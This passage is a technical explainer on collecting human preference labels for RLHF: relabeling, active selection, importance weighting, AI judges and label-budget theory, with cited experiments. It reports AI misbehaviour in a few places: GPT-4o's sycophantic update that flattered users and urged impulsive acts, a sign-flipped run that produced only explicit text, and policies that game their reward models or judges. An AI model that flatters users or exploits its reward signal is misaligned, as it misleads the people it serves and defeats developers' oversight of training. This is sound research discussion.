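In one training run, the researchers were asleep and didn't discover a serious bug until training had finished. A code change had flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but flipping both kept the text fluent. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers suggest giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull.

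Faulty labels were harder to detect. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, first had a few trusted people answer a set of test questions. It then mixed these questions into its freelancers' work and removed freelancers who answered them badly. With continuous collection, a reward model might train on a poor worker's labels before the company identified that worker. Declines in label quality often became apparent only after a training run had ended, sometimes well after.

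The test questions also went out of date. They used outputs of the original policy, so once the policy had changed, labelers could in principle tell them apart from ordinary work. Quality control had the same weakness as the reward model, because both relied on outputs that the policy no longer produced. A developer who relabels needs new test questions, answered by the most trusted experts, as well as new labels.

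Developers also pay for test questions and discarded labels, which published label counts leave out. Ziegler and colleagues write that this overhead can easily exceed the number of labels used in a short training run, although it was modest in their longer ones. If developers discard half the labels, k is 0.5 and each remaining label costs twice as much. Keeping reliable workers for several projects spreads the cost of finding them.

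Relabeling works better if the same experts return each round and have time to read, but working conditions may make that difficult. 凤凰网 describes a worker whose project paused two days after she started and was canceled within days. A worker interviewed in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said a client sharply reduced the time allowed per task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the workforce. These are individual accounts, so they don't show how common such conditions are.

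### Why they planned to use batches

These problems led Ziegler and colleagues to plan to collect labels in batches in future work. The slower pace leaves time to find workers who label poorly before any model trains on their labels, and engineers can repeatedly retrain the reward model on the same batch without running the rest of the system.

Human labels are expensive, so there are few enough of them to retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels, old and new, each time a batch arrives. Ziegler and colleagues also cite earlier research on dialogue in which batched and continuous training performed similarly in simulation. The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the reward model between batches, so the policy can move well beyond the outputs that the latest labels cover.

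### Fresh labels can be poor labels

Speed also affected what the labels measured. Ziegler and colleagues later checked how often two people chose the same output as the best of four. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Who chose | Cheerful passages | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

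On summaries, labelers agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers, though the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that labelers shared the habit described earlier of quickly checking for copied sentences, which would produce this pattern. They say they didn't catch this because quality control is difficult when labels are collected continuously. Even their experiments with labels from the original policy used the same fast service, so time pressure affected both kinds of labels.

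In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted during training because they adjusted to the policy's changing outputs. When this happens, a 7 late in training doesn't mean the same as a 7 early on, and a reward model trained on both gets inconsistent labels. Comparing outputs with each other avoids this problem.

OpenAI had a more serious case in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost almost nothing and apply to the answers that deployed models are giving, so they can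 be cheaper and fresher than expert labels. But users sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 1.5 points from user ratings. Flattery then raises the combined reward when user ratings have more than 40% of the weight, even though the primary signal penalizes it as much as before.

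OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI calls the account an early assessment. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor test for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged. The expert testers' doubts proved more reliable than the users' approval. More ratings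 from the same users would have repeated the bias, even if they had rated recent outputs.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Developers can spend less on expert labels by asking only about the outputs from which the reward model would learn most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways to choose these outputs. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule chose two for comparison. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human judgments stood in for the experts. The learned reward model was updated after every 32 labels, before the next selection. The final policy generated 100 answers and returned the one that the learned reward model scored highest.

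The baseline rule picked two answers at random. A second rule, Boltzmann exploration, favored answers that the reward model scored highly. The other two rules used ten small reward models and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. One of these, infomax, chose the pair for which the ten models' predictions varied most. The other, double Thompson sampling, drew one of the ten models at random and took the answer it scored highest, then kept drawing until it found a model that scored a different answer highest. The expert therefore compared two answers that each had some chance of being the best.

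Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept using labels to resolve uncertainty about answers that earlier labels had already shown to be poor, which doesn't help a policy that will never choose those answers.

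The three-answer example shows how selection can greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed. The labeled policy produces C, the bloated answer, 1% of the time, so about 2% of random pairs compare C with something else. If the policy draws 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is C. The mistaken reward model gives C the highest score, so a rule that always includes the highest-scoring answer would send C to the experts in 63% of comparisons. Out of 1,000 labels, as many as 630 could then expose the error, compared with about 20 for random pairs. Selection would not help with an answer that the policy produces once in a billion samples, because 100 draws would almost never include it.

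Part of the measured saving probably comes from labeling answers closer to those the final policy used. That policy picked the highest-scoring of 100 Gemini Nano answers. Double Thompson sampling chose answers closer to these than the baseline did, which labeled ordinary Gemini Nano answers. Using uncertainty to choose answers also mattered, since Boltzmann exploration favors high-scoring answers too and needed many more labels. But Gemini Nano itself never changed, and a best-of-100 policy is at most 3.6 nats from it, so the experiment doesn't test choosing answers to label while the policy keeps changing.

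Asghari and colleagues did let the policy change in their larger follow-up, in which fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000 from the original policy. At $8.75 per comparison, that would reduce expert pay from $1.75 million to less than $175,000. They also project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected the old way, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 labels they tested. The simulated expert that supplied the labels also judged the results. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier research at two to five times, although some of them had reported a tenfold saving in 2024. To measure what selection adds to fresh labels, the baseline should also use labels on the current policy's outputs, as the baselines in *AERO* (2026) do.

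Reducing the number of labels may not reduce spending by the same proportion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for how informative they are can produce ones that people find hard to answer. If the selected comparisons take ten minutes each and random ones take five, a tenfold reduction in labels reduces expert hours only fivefold. Neither Google experiment could measure this effect, because both used simulated experts, which don't slow down on hard questions. Selection also requires more computation. If an agent runs for an hour per attempt, choosing one pair from sixteen attempts would require sixteen hours of running time, compared with two for a random pair.

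Selection is also harder with large batches. According to the same survey, a batch needs variety because many questions that each look informative may all cover the same thing. Dwaracherla and colleagues could revise their choices after every 32 labels, and Asghari and colleagues after every 64. A developer who sends out 10,000 comparisons at once, to leave time for quality control, has to choose them all before seeing any labels, so they may save less.

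## Getting more from old labels or cheaper judges

Even when developers choose carefully which outputs to label, an expert still has to judge each one. Developers can reduce the cost of expert labeling by reusing existing labels or by having an AI model judge the policy's new outputs.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is usually the wrong one for the current policy. Their remedy needs no new outputs or labels. For each old comparison, developers compute how likely the two outputs are under the current policy π and under the labeled policy μ. They then multiply the comparison's loss by the product of the two density ratios,

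w = [π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)]

and retrain the reward model. This is importance weighting. On average, the weighted loss over the old policy's pairs equals the ordinary loss over the current policy's pairs. In the three-answer example, the weights change the old comparisons as follows.

| Pair | Expected number in 1,000 old pairs | Weight | Share of total weight on distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
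| A and B | 162 | 0.25 | 9% |
| A and C | 18 | 7.8 | 30% |
| B and C | 1.8 | 156 | 61% |

With unlimited labels, the weighted fit gives −0.86 points per hundred words, the same as fresh labels would. But with 1,000 labels, about two comparisons carry most of the weight. The usual formula gives an effective sample size of about five for the 182 comparisons of distinct answers.

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Let W be the largest weight, L the largest possible loss on one comparison and n the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

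4W · ℛ + W · L · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

Here ℛ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models of the chosen kind can fit random noise in n comparisons. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so keeping the bound unchanged when W doubles requires four times as many labels. With a largest weight of 156, it would require about 24,000 times as many. Based on the effective sample size, the factor would be nearer 40, so the bound is probably very pessimistic here.

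Weighting can't supply information about outputs that the experts almost never saw. In the earlier example, an output rose from one in a million samples to 1%, so its density ratio is 10,000. But a set of 10,000 old labels almost certainly doesn't include that output, in which case the weighted loss has no term for it. The correction is right on average over all the datasets that developers might have collected, but not necessarily for the one they have.

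The problem is worse for language models because the density ratio of a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so weights can differ by many orders of magnitude. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction), which reduces variance but brings back some bias. In their language-model experiments, they capped the weights at 10 and then flattened them with η = 0.001. With these settings, no comparison counts more than 1.002 times as much as it would without weighting, and one that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still counts about 0.9 times as much. They liken η = 0.001 to averaging the density ratios over the tokens of a 106-token answer, but a geometric mean over 106 tokens would use an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009.

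Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the researchers worked in stages. In each stage, they trained the policy on 100,000 outputs, retrained the reward model on the reweighted labels, and made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels, about 278,000 in all, and compared the final outputs with the reference answers in each dataset. The table gives the policies' win rates.

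| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 63% | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 81% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47% | 75% |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Pythia, 1 billion | 21% | 25% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66% | 70% |

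The extra retraining lengthened a run by about a fifth. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57% to 70%.

It is less clear that the weights cause the improvement. In a single-seed test on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, a policy that kept the first reward model and only moved the reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The other 4 points are not much more than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Values of η from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend. Because the weights are so close to one, the experiments are a much better test of staged training than of importance weighting.

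### Matching the features of new outputs

Unlabeled outputs of the current policy cost almost nothing, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses them to adapt the reward model's features, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. The paper's method, DIAL, attaches two small networks to a language model. One computes the reward and learns from the labeled pairs. The other, the critic, also gives each output a number, and is trained to make the average for labeled outputs differ as much as possible from the average for unlabeled ones, with a limit on how steeply the number can change as the features change. The largest possible gap is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one set of features must move to become the other. Meanwhile, the language model is trained to shrink this distance until the critic can no longer separate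 labeled outputs from unlabeled ones. Unlike a density ratio, the distance stays finite even if the two sets don't overlap.

Wu and Choudhury bound the reward model's error on the new outputs by its error on the labeled ones plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, where K limits how steeply the reward can change. But matching the two sets doesn't ensure that good new outputs match good old ones. In the three-answer example, B and C are both longer than A, so training could match C's features to B's. The distance would shrink, and C would get B's high score. The bound is therefore useful only if experts give similar judgments to outputs with similar features, which we can't establish from unlabeled outputs.

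DIAL worked best where the same judgment applied to text in a different form. Using English labels and unlabeled translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, it raised a 2-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on the translations from 62% to 66%, about the same as training with labels in those languages. With ten labeled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabeled examples, it raised accuracy from 85% to 92%. The gain was small when the task changed. When a reward model trained on short argument fragments scored long student essays, DIAL raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.51 to 0.56, while training with labels on the essays gave 0.86.

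All of these tests measured accuracy on fixed collections of text. A policy that has drifted by exploiting a reward model is a harder case, because its outputs tend to differ from the old ones in ways that the old labels are not enough to judge. Developers would also have to repeat the matching as the policy changed.

### Pseudo-labels from the policy's own outputs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) generates the missing labels automatically. For each prompt, the current policy writes ten outputs, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half the outputs, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred output and a random output from another group becomes the rejected one. The reward model then learns from both the human labels and these pseudo-labels, and the policy trains again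 with the new reward model.

This assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is usually the best. That is reasonable for a factual question, where correct answers agree and mistakes vary. It fails once a policy has learned to exploit its reward model. In the three-answer example, the trained policy produces C 70% of the time, so if we sample ten outputs, there is about a 95% chance that at least five are C. The pseudo-labels would then rank C, the worst answer, above A and B.

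The requirement for a large group also excludes most open-ended prompts, which are often the ones for which a developer most needs an expert's judgment. A request to explain why the sky is blue passed, but a request to describe the life and reign of Charles II did not, because its ten outputs had too little in common.

Even with this filter, the pseudo-labels agreed with a simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the reward model's own ranking. If labels are correct with probability a and their errors are random, the number of labels needed to tell which of two kinds of output is better grows as 1/(2a − 1)². At 59% accuracy, this takes about 31 times as many labels as it would if every label were correct. It is practical to generate that many pseudo-labels, but their errors are unlikely to be random.

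The measured gains were small. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 10,000 human labels, people preferred the pseudo-label method's outputs to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. The test had 805 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. Another version, which used the new outputs only to adapt the reward model's features, reached 56.5%. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the pseudo-label method, it won 57% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, against 63% for PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds. On the chatbot task, it beat PPO with one policy and lost to it with the other.

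### A few fresh labels and a reward model that labels the rest

A few fresh labels can correct a mistake that old labels did not rule out. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on such labels and use it to judge many more outputs. They reason that learning to recognize a good output takes fewer labels than learning to produce one.

The policy and the reward model both start from 1,600 labels on early outputs. The policy then generates pairs of outputs, the reward model picks the better one in each pair, and the policy trains on the result with the DPO loss. Periodically, the developers collect expert labels for some of the latest pairs, usually those with the closest scores, and update both models. In the main experiments, a run used 1,000 to 4,000 fresh expert labels and 16,000 to 64,000 labels from the reward model. The reward model trains only on expert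 labels, so its own labeling errors don't enter its training data. When the researchers instead used the policy as its own judge, training failed to converge on two of four tasks.

A program or a pair of language models could compute the rewards for those four tasks, so accuracy could be tracked throughout training. The accuracy of a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 old labels fell as the policy changed, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing. The D2PO reward model, which was updated regularly, stayed better than chance, and its accuracy sometimes rose. This is among the clearest evidence that a few thousand labels can be more useful than 50,000 if some of them are fresh.

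It is less certain how many fresh labels the intermediate judge saves. On a task that rewarded fitting common words into a short text, D2PO needed about 100 fresh labels to match DPO with 300 fresh labels and no intermediate judge. Neither number includes the 1,600 initial labels. On arithmetic, D2PO showed no clear saving. On general chat prompts, it reached higher reward than the alternatives, but results on an independent benchmark were mixed. D2PO scored 8.3% against 6.4% with GPT-4 as the expert, and 6.3% against 10.4% with a large reward model as the expert.

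D2PO still needs expert labels at every interval. Between intervals, the reward model has to generalize to whatever the policy produces next, as in ordinary relabeling. In the chat experiment, though, GPT-4 acted as the expert, and 500 labels cost $60, or 12 cents each. The earlier estimate for paying a human expert to compare two short answers was $8.75.

### Online AI feedback

At such prices, developers can have an AI model label outputs at every training step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, do this without a separate reward model. At each step, the current policy writes two outputs for a prompt, and a larger language model judges which is better. The researchers show the judge the pair in both orders and average its scores so that neither position has an advantage. They then update the policy once, using the DPO loss or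 a similar one. The labels always cover the policy's current outputs because the judge labels each pair in the same step that the policy writes it.

The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version. Human raters compared the policy's outputs with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on human labels collected in advance.

| Task | Online AI feedback better | Tie | Human labels collected in advance better |
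|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Raters also compared summaries from four methods at once, and they preferred online AI feedback 58% of the time and RLHF with a reward model 6% of the time. Developers can change the judge's standard by rewriting its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the responses were still better than the starting policy's.

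These results show that fresh labels from a capable AI judge can be more useful than old labels from people, but not how long that advantage lasts. According to AI judges, ordinary DPO deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 steps while online DPO kept improving, but those judges may share the training judge's blind spots. The human evaluation would not show any later decline, because the researchers picked the best version of each policy beforehand.

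Part of the gain may also come from the judge's greater ability, which a small policy could learn in simpler ways. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether reinforcement learning on AI feedback is worth its complexity. A useful baseline would be to fine-tune the small policy on answers written by the large judge model.

How developers question the judge also matters. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that an AI model's numerical scores agreed with people more consistently than its choices between two outputs. They used the scores to weight examples for supervised fine-tuning, and report better results than online AI feedback. But GPT-4 Turbo was one of the evaluators, so those results depend partly on an AI's judgment. Higher overall agreement also doesn't show that a judge stays accurate as the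 policy learns to score well with it.

### Whether AI judges stay accurate

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tracked a judge's accuracy during training. Each policy trained against a judge built from the same model as the policy, while a stronger model stood in for the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. These gains are the benchmark for the cheaper methods.

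When the researchers trained policies on the judge's scores alone, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps. Even when they stopped near the peak, the policies achieved only 8% of the possible gain on stories and 39% on plans. The judge and the expert agreed less as training continued.

Ye and Benton explain why this agreement matters by approximating one small training step. Let A be the amount by which the judge's score for an output exceeds the average for its prompt. Training changes the output's probability by about η · π · A, where η here is the step size. If R is the expert's score, the average expert score therefore changes by about

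η · average of (A · R) over the current policy's outputs

This is positive if judge and expert are positively correlated on those outputs. In the three-answer example, the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.58 on the labeled policy's outputs but −0.75 on the trained policy's, so further training lowers the gold reward. The approximation failed in some later rounds, when the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was still positive.

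Fresh expert feedback improved the judge, but the results depended on how the judge learned from it. Ye and Benton first put the expert's guidance into the judge's prompt as a grading rubric. For stories, this achieved up to 35% of the possible gain with about 3,000 expert-graded samples, a fiftieth of the number used for direct training. They used most of those samples to choose rubrics and check for overoptimization. Later rubrics added almost nothing, and for plans, rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

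Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written assessments worked much better. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. It achieved about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training. For stories, achieving the full gain took a third as many samples as direct training, and for plans it took a tenth as many.

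The written reasons were essential. A judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 steps in every round, even though each update restored its agreement with the expert on current outputs. Comments alone worked as well as comments with scores. Developers who relabel might therefore get more from an expert by asking for reasons as well as a verdict, although writing them takes longer. For stories, a twentieth of the samples is still roughly 7,500 assessments, or 3,750 hours if each takes a person half an hour.

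The experiments covered two tasks with one or two runs per method, and both experts were AI models. The judges were no stronger than the policies, unlike the judge Guo and colleagues used. A much stronger judge might stay accurate longer, but developers at the frontier may have no stronger model.

### Which methods still need experts

Cheap labels can replace expert labels if their errors are random. Suppose experts prefer B to C 90% of the time, and an AI judge reverses a random fifth of their choices. The judge then prefers B 74% of the time, so B will still rank first given enough labels. But if C is longer, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will rank C first however many labels it supplies. Training makes such systematic errors more harmful, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

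| Method | Fresh expert labels | Effect on the need for experts | Main source of added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | None | Delays it while old labels still cover the new outputs | A few heavily weighted comparisons |
| DIAL | None | Delays it if experts judge similar features alike | Bad outputs matched to good ones |
| Pseudo-labels | None | Delays it at best | The policy's own habits |
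| D2PO | Small batches | Reduces the number of labels | The reward model's mistakes between batches |
| Online AI feedback | None | Replaces experts while the judge agrees with them | The judge's biases |
| AI judge retrained on written feedback | Thousands of assessments | Reduces the number of labels | The judge's mistakes between updates |

Only online AI feedback can replace expert labels throughout training, and the evidence that it does so safely is limited to tasks the judge already handles well. Developers can't confirm that the judge handles a new task well by asking another AI model, which may have the same biases. They need experts to compare a random sample of the policy's current outputs, and to repeat this as the policy changes. The 320 comparisons in the earlier audit example would estimate a judge's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, and would cost little compared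 with having experts supply every training label.

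## How much policy movement a label budget supports

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels needs to know how far those labels let the policy move. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more labels gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the coefficients of their curves followed no simple rule as the number of labels changed. Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule for labels that developers collect once, on outputs of the reference policy. Much less is known about labels collected over several rounds.

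### A joint limit on labels and movement

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large pool of possible outputs. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Experts compare M pairs of outputs. The policy then receives a prompt and picks a relevant output, while staying within K nats of a reference policy whose choices don't depend on the rewards. Its average gain over the reference policy satisfies

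gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the σ√(2K) ceiling from earlier. The part with M comes from counting the outputs that experts have compared. M pairs contain at most 2M different outputs, and the labels carry no information about any others, so picking an output that no expert has compared gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best compared output that is relevant to the prompt, and on average at most 2pM compared outputs are relevant.

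It remains to limit how good the best of these can be. Let Z be the amount by which its reward exceeds μ, or zero if none does. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the relevant compared outputs, where R is an output's reward. Each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so e^(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, which gives

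average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

This argument depends only on how many outputs the experts saw, so the ceiling would be the same if they reported exact scores instead of preferences. Improving the reward model can't raise the ceiling. Label errors don't change it, but they make it harder to reach.

The two limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM). Movement past that point can't raise the ceiling. The numbers below are for the case where every output is relevant to every prompt (p = 1).

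| Labels | Usable KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ |

Ten times as many labels support about 2.3 more nats of policy movement, the natural logarithm of ten. At the earlier estimate of $8.75 in expert pay per comparison, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 costs almost $800,000 more and raises the ceiling by half a standard deviation.

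Developers can't measure p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized way to describe how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. Its value greatly affects how much policy movement a label budget supports. With p = 0.01, 10,000 labels support only 5.3 nats.

The ceiling also somewhat overstates what a developer can reach. To show how much is achievable, Aouad and colleagues have the experts compare every pair within a small set of outputs. With 10,000 labels they can rank 141 outputs completely, and the best of 141 is about 2.6σ above average, well short of the 4.5σ ceiling. For very large budgets and p = 1, this procedure approaches 71% of the ceiling and uses about half the KL divergence in the table.

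Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM), since a faster increase risks overoptimization. But their theorem doesn't show where gold reward starts to fall. In their model, a policy that made ideal use of the labels would lose nothing by moving further. The fall in Gao's experiments requires a reward model that overrates outputs without good evidence. With such a model, gold reward can start to fall well before the policy reaches the usable divergence in the table.

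### A test with a simulated expert

Aouad and colleagues tested the label part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of experts. A 4-billion-parameter chat model served as the reference policy and wrote 600 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

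They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 outputs each, applied best-of-n with each reward model, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the same outputs by the formula for π* to imitate training with a KL penalty. They fitted four curves to the smallest proxy's peak gains under best-of-n.

| Peak gain grows in a straight line with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
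|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than the number of labels or its square root. It is harder to tell whether it follows √(ln M) or ln M, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and ln M fitted slightly better when simulated noise flipped a third of the labels. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) fitted better for the two larger proxies. The choice hardly matters to a developer within the tested range, since both curves imply that each tenfold increase in labels adds a similar, modest gain.

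The experiment supports the shape of the curve but not its height, because each fit had a free slope and a free intercept. It also measured how high the peak was, not the KL divergence at which the peak occurred, so it doesn't directly test the usable divergences in the table.

The results suggest that those values are too high. Best-of-8,192 moves the policy only 8.0 nats. With p = 1, the KL limit would be lower than the label limit for any budget above about 1,500 labels, and the ceiling would stop rising there. But the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000 labels, so labels were still the limiting factor. If the ceiling were tight, p would have to be below about 0.005, and 10,000 labels would then support at most 4.6 nats.

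Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the gain may come from the greater variety of prompts, and a developer who bought more labels for the same prompts might gain less. The gold scores also weren't exactly normal. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution was skewed, with a long tail of poor outputs, which tends to make outstanding outputs rarer than the theorem assumes.

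### A minimum number of labels

The formula gives some usable movement for any number of labels, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Optimizing against those models barely raised gold reward. Above 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

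The reward models trained on small datasets were limited by the number of comparisons, not the number of training steps. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, with no change in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps as the four passes, but gave a loss of 0.655 and substantially higher gold reward.

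In that setup, 1,000 labels would have supported almost no useful movement, rather than 7.6 nats. But the threshold may be specific to that setup. Larger reward models did not need far fewer labels to cross it, which contradicted other results at OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspect this finding is an artifact. The newer reward models that Aouad and colleagues used improved fairly smoothly from 600 labels upward.

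Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. If this holds, a developer could make up for some missing labels by using a larger reward model, and use validation loss to judge how many labels the extra size replaces.

### Labels from a policy that has already improved

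The theorem assumes that developers choose pairs of outputs without any information about the outputs' rewards. Relabeling breaks this assumption because the experts compare outputs from a policy that has already learned from the first labels, and those outputs are better than average if training has gone well.

The model is also limited by its assumption that rewards are independent. A good reward for one output implies nothing about any other, so the policy can improve only by picking outputs that experts have already compared. A real language model can learn what experts liked about some outputs and write new ones with the same qualities. The formula therefore doesn't show how much labels on an improved policy would help. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive label collection, human labels and actual policy training to future work.

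Their curve helps explain why fresh labels can appear to save so many old ones. With p = 1, going from 20,000 old labels to 200,000 raises the ceiling by only 10%. A method that improved the policy by about that much would seem to save nine tenths of the labels, roughly the saving Asghari and colleagues measured. Going from a million labels to a billion raises the ceiling by 21%, so even their projected thousandfold saving might reflect a moderate improvement in the policy. However, they measured win rates, which needn't follow the same curve. They also cite earlier work in which much larger preference datasets brought insignificant gains.

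Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyze the case in which the policy changes between batches. In each round, experts compare pairs from the current policy, and DPO updates the policy on the new batch. The goal is the best policy under a fixed KL penalty. Let ε be the acceptable error in the final policy's parameters, and let T be a number that grows as coverage of the goal gets worse. Apart from constants, the labels needed in total are

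labels on the starting policy only: at least T/ε², in the worst case

labels on the current policy in each round: T · ln(1/ε)

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many labels if they all come from the starting policy, but only twice as many if they come from the current one.

A first batch of about T labels is enough to bring the policy somewhat closer to the goal. Every policy that close to the goal covers the goal's outputs better than the starting policy did, so a second batch of the same size is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor in every round. If the batch is smaller than T, the first update might not bring the policy close enough, and this rate is no longer guaranteed.

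The penalty affects how large that batch must be. Halving the penalty doubles the distance R between the reference policy's parameters and the goal's, and T can be as large as e^(2R), though it is often far smaller. If R rises from 2 to 4, this bound rises from about 55 to about 3,000. A developer with a small budget per round may therefore need a strong penalty for the first batch to be of any use.

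The proof covers a simple class of policies, in which each output's log probability depends linearly on known features, and assumes that one of these policies matches the goal exactly. If none does, Kim and colleagues expect an extra error that more expert labels can't remove. Their method also discards earlier batches, whereas Wolf and colleagues got better results in their experiments by pooling batches.

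Kim and colleagues propose a way to design the comparisons in advance so that together they cover all the features evenly. Two rounds are then enough, regardless of how well the starting policy covers the goal. At least in this simplified setting, choosing comparisons carefully can replace many rounds of relabeling.

### Predicted gains from several rounds

Gao and colleagues extend their curve for reinforcement learning to k rounds. With d = √KL, a single round gives a gain of d(α − β ln d). If the policy covers a distance d/k in each of k rounds, with fresh labels and a new reward model every time, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

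R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Relabeling thus adds β · d · ln k. It doesn't change the α term, which Gao and colleagues think partly reflects ordinary reward-model noise, so more rounds don't reduce that noise.

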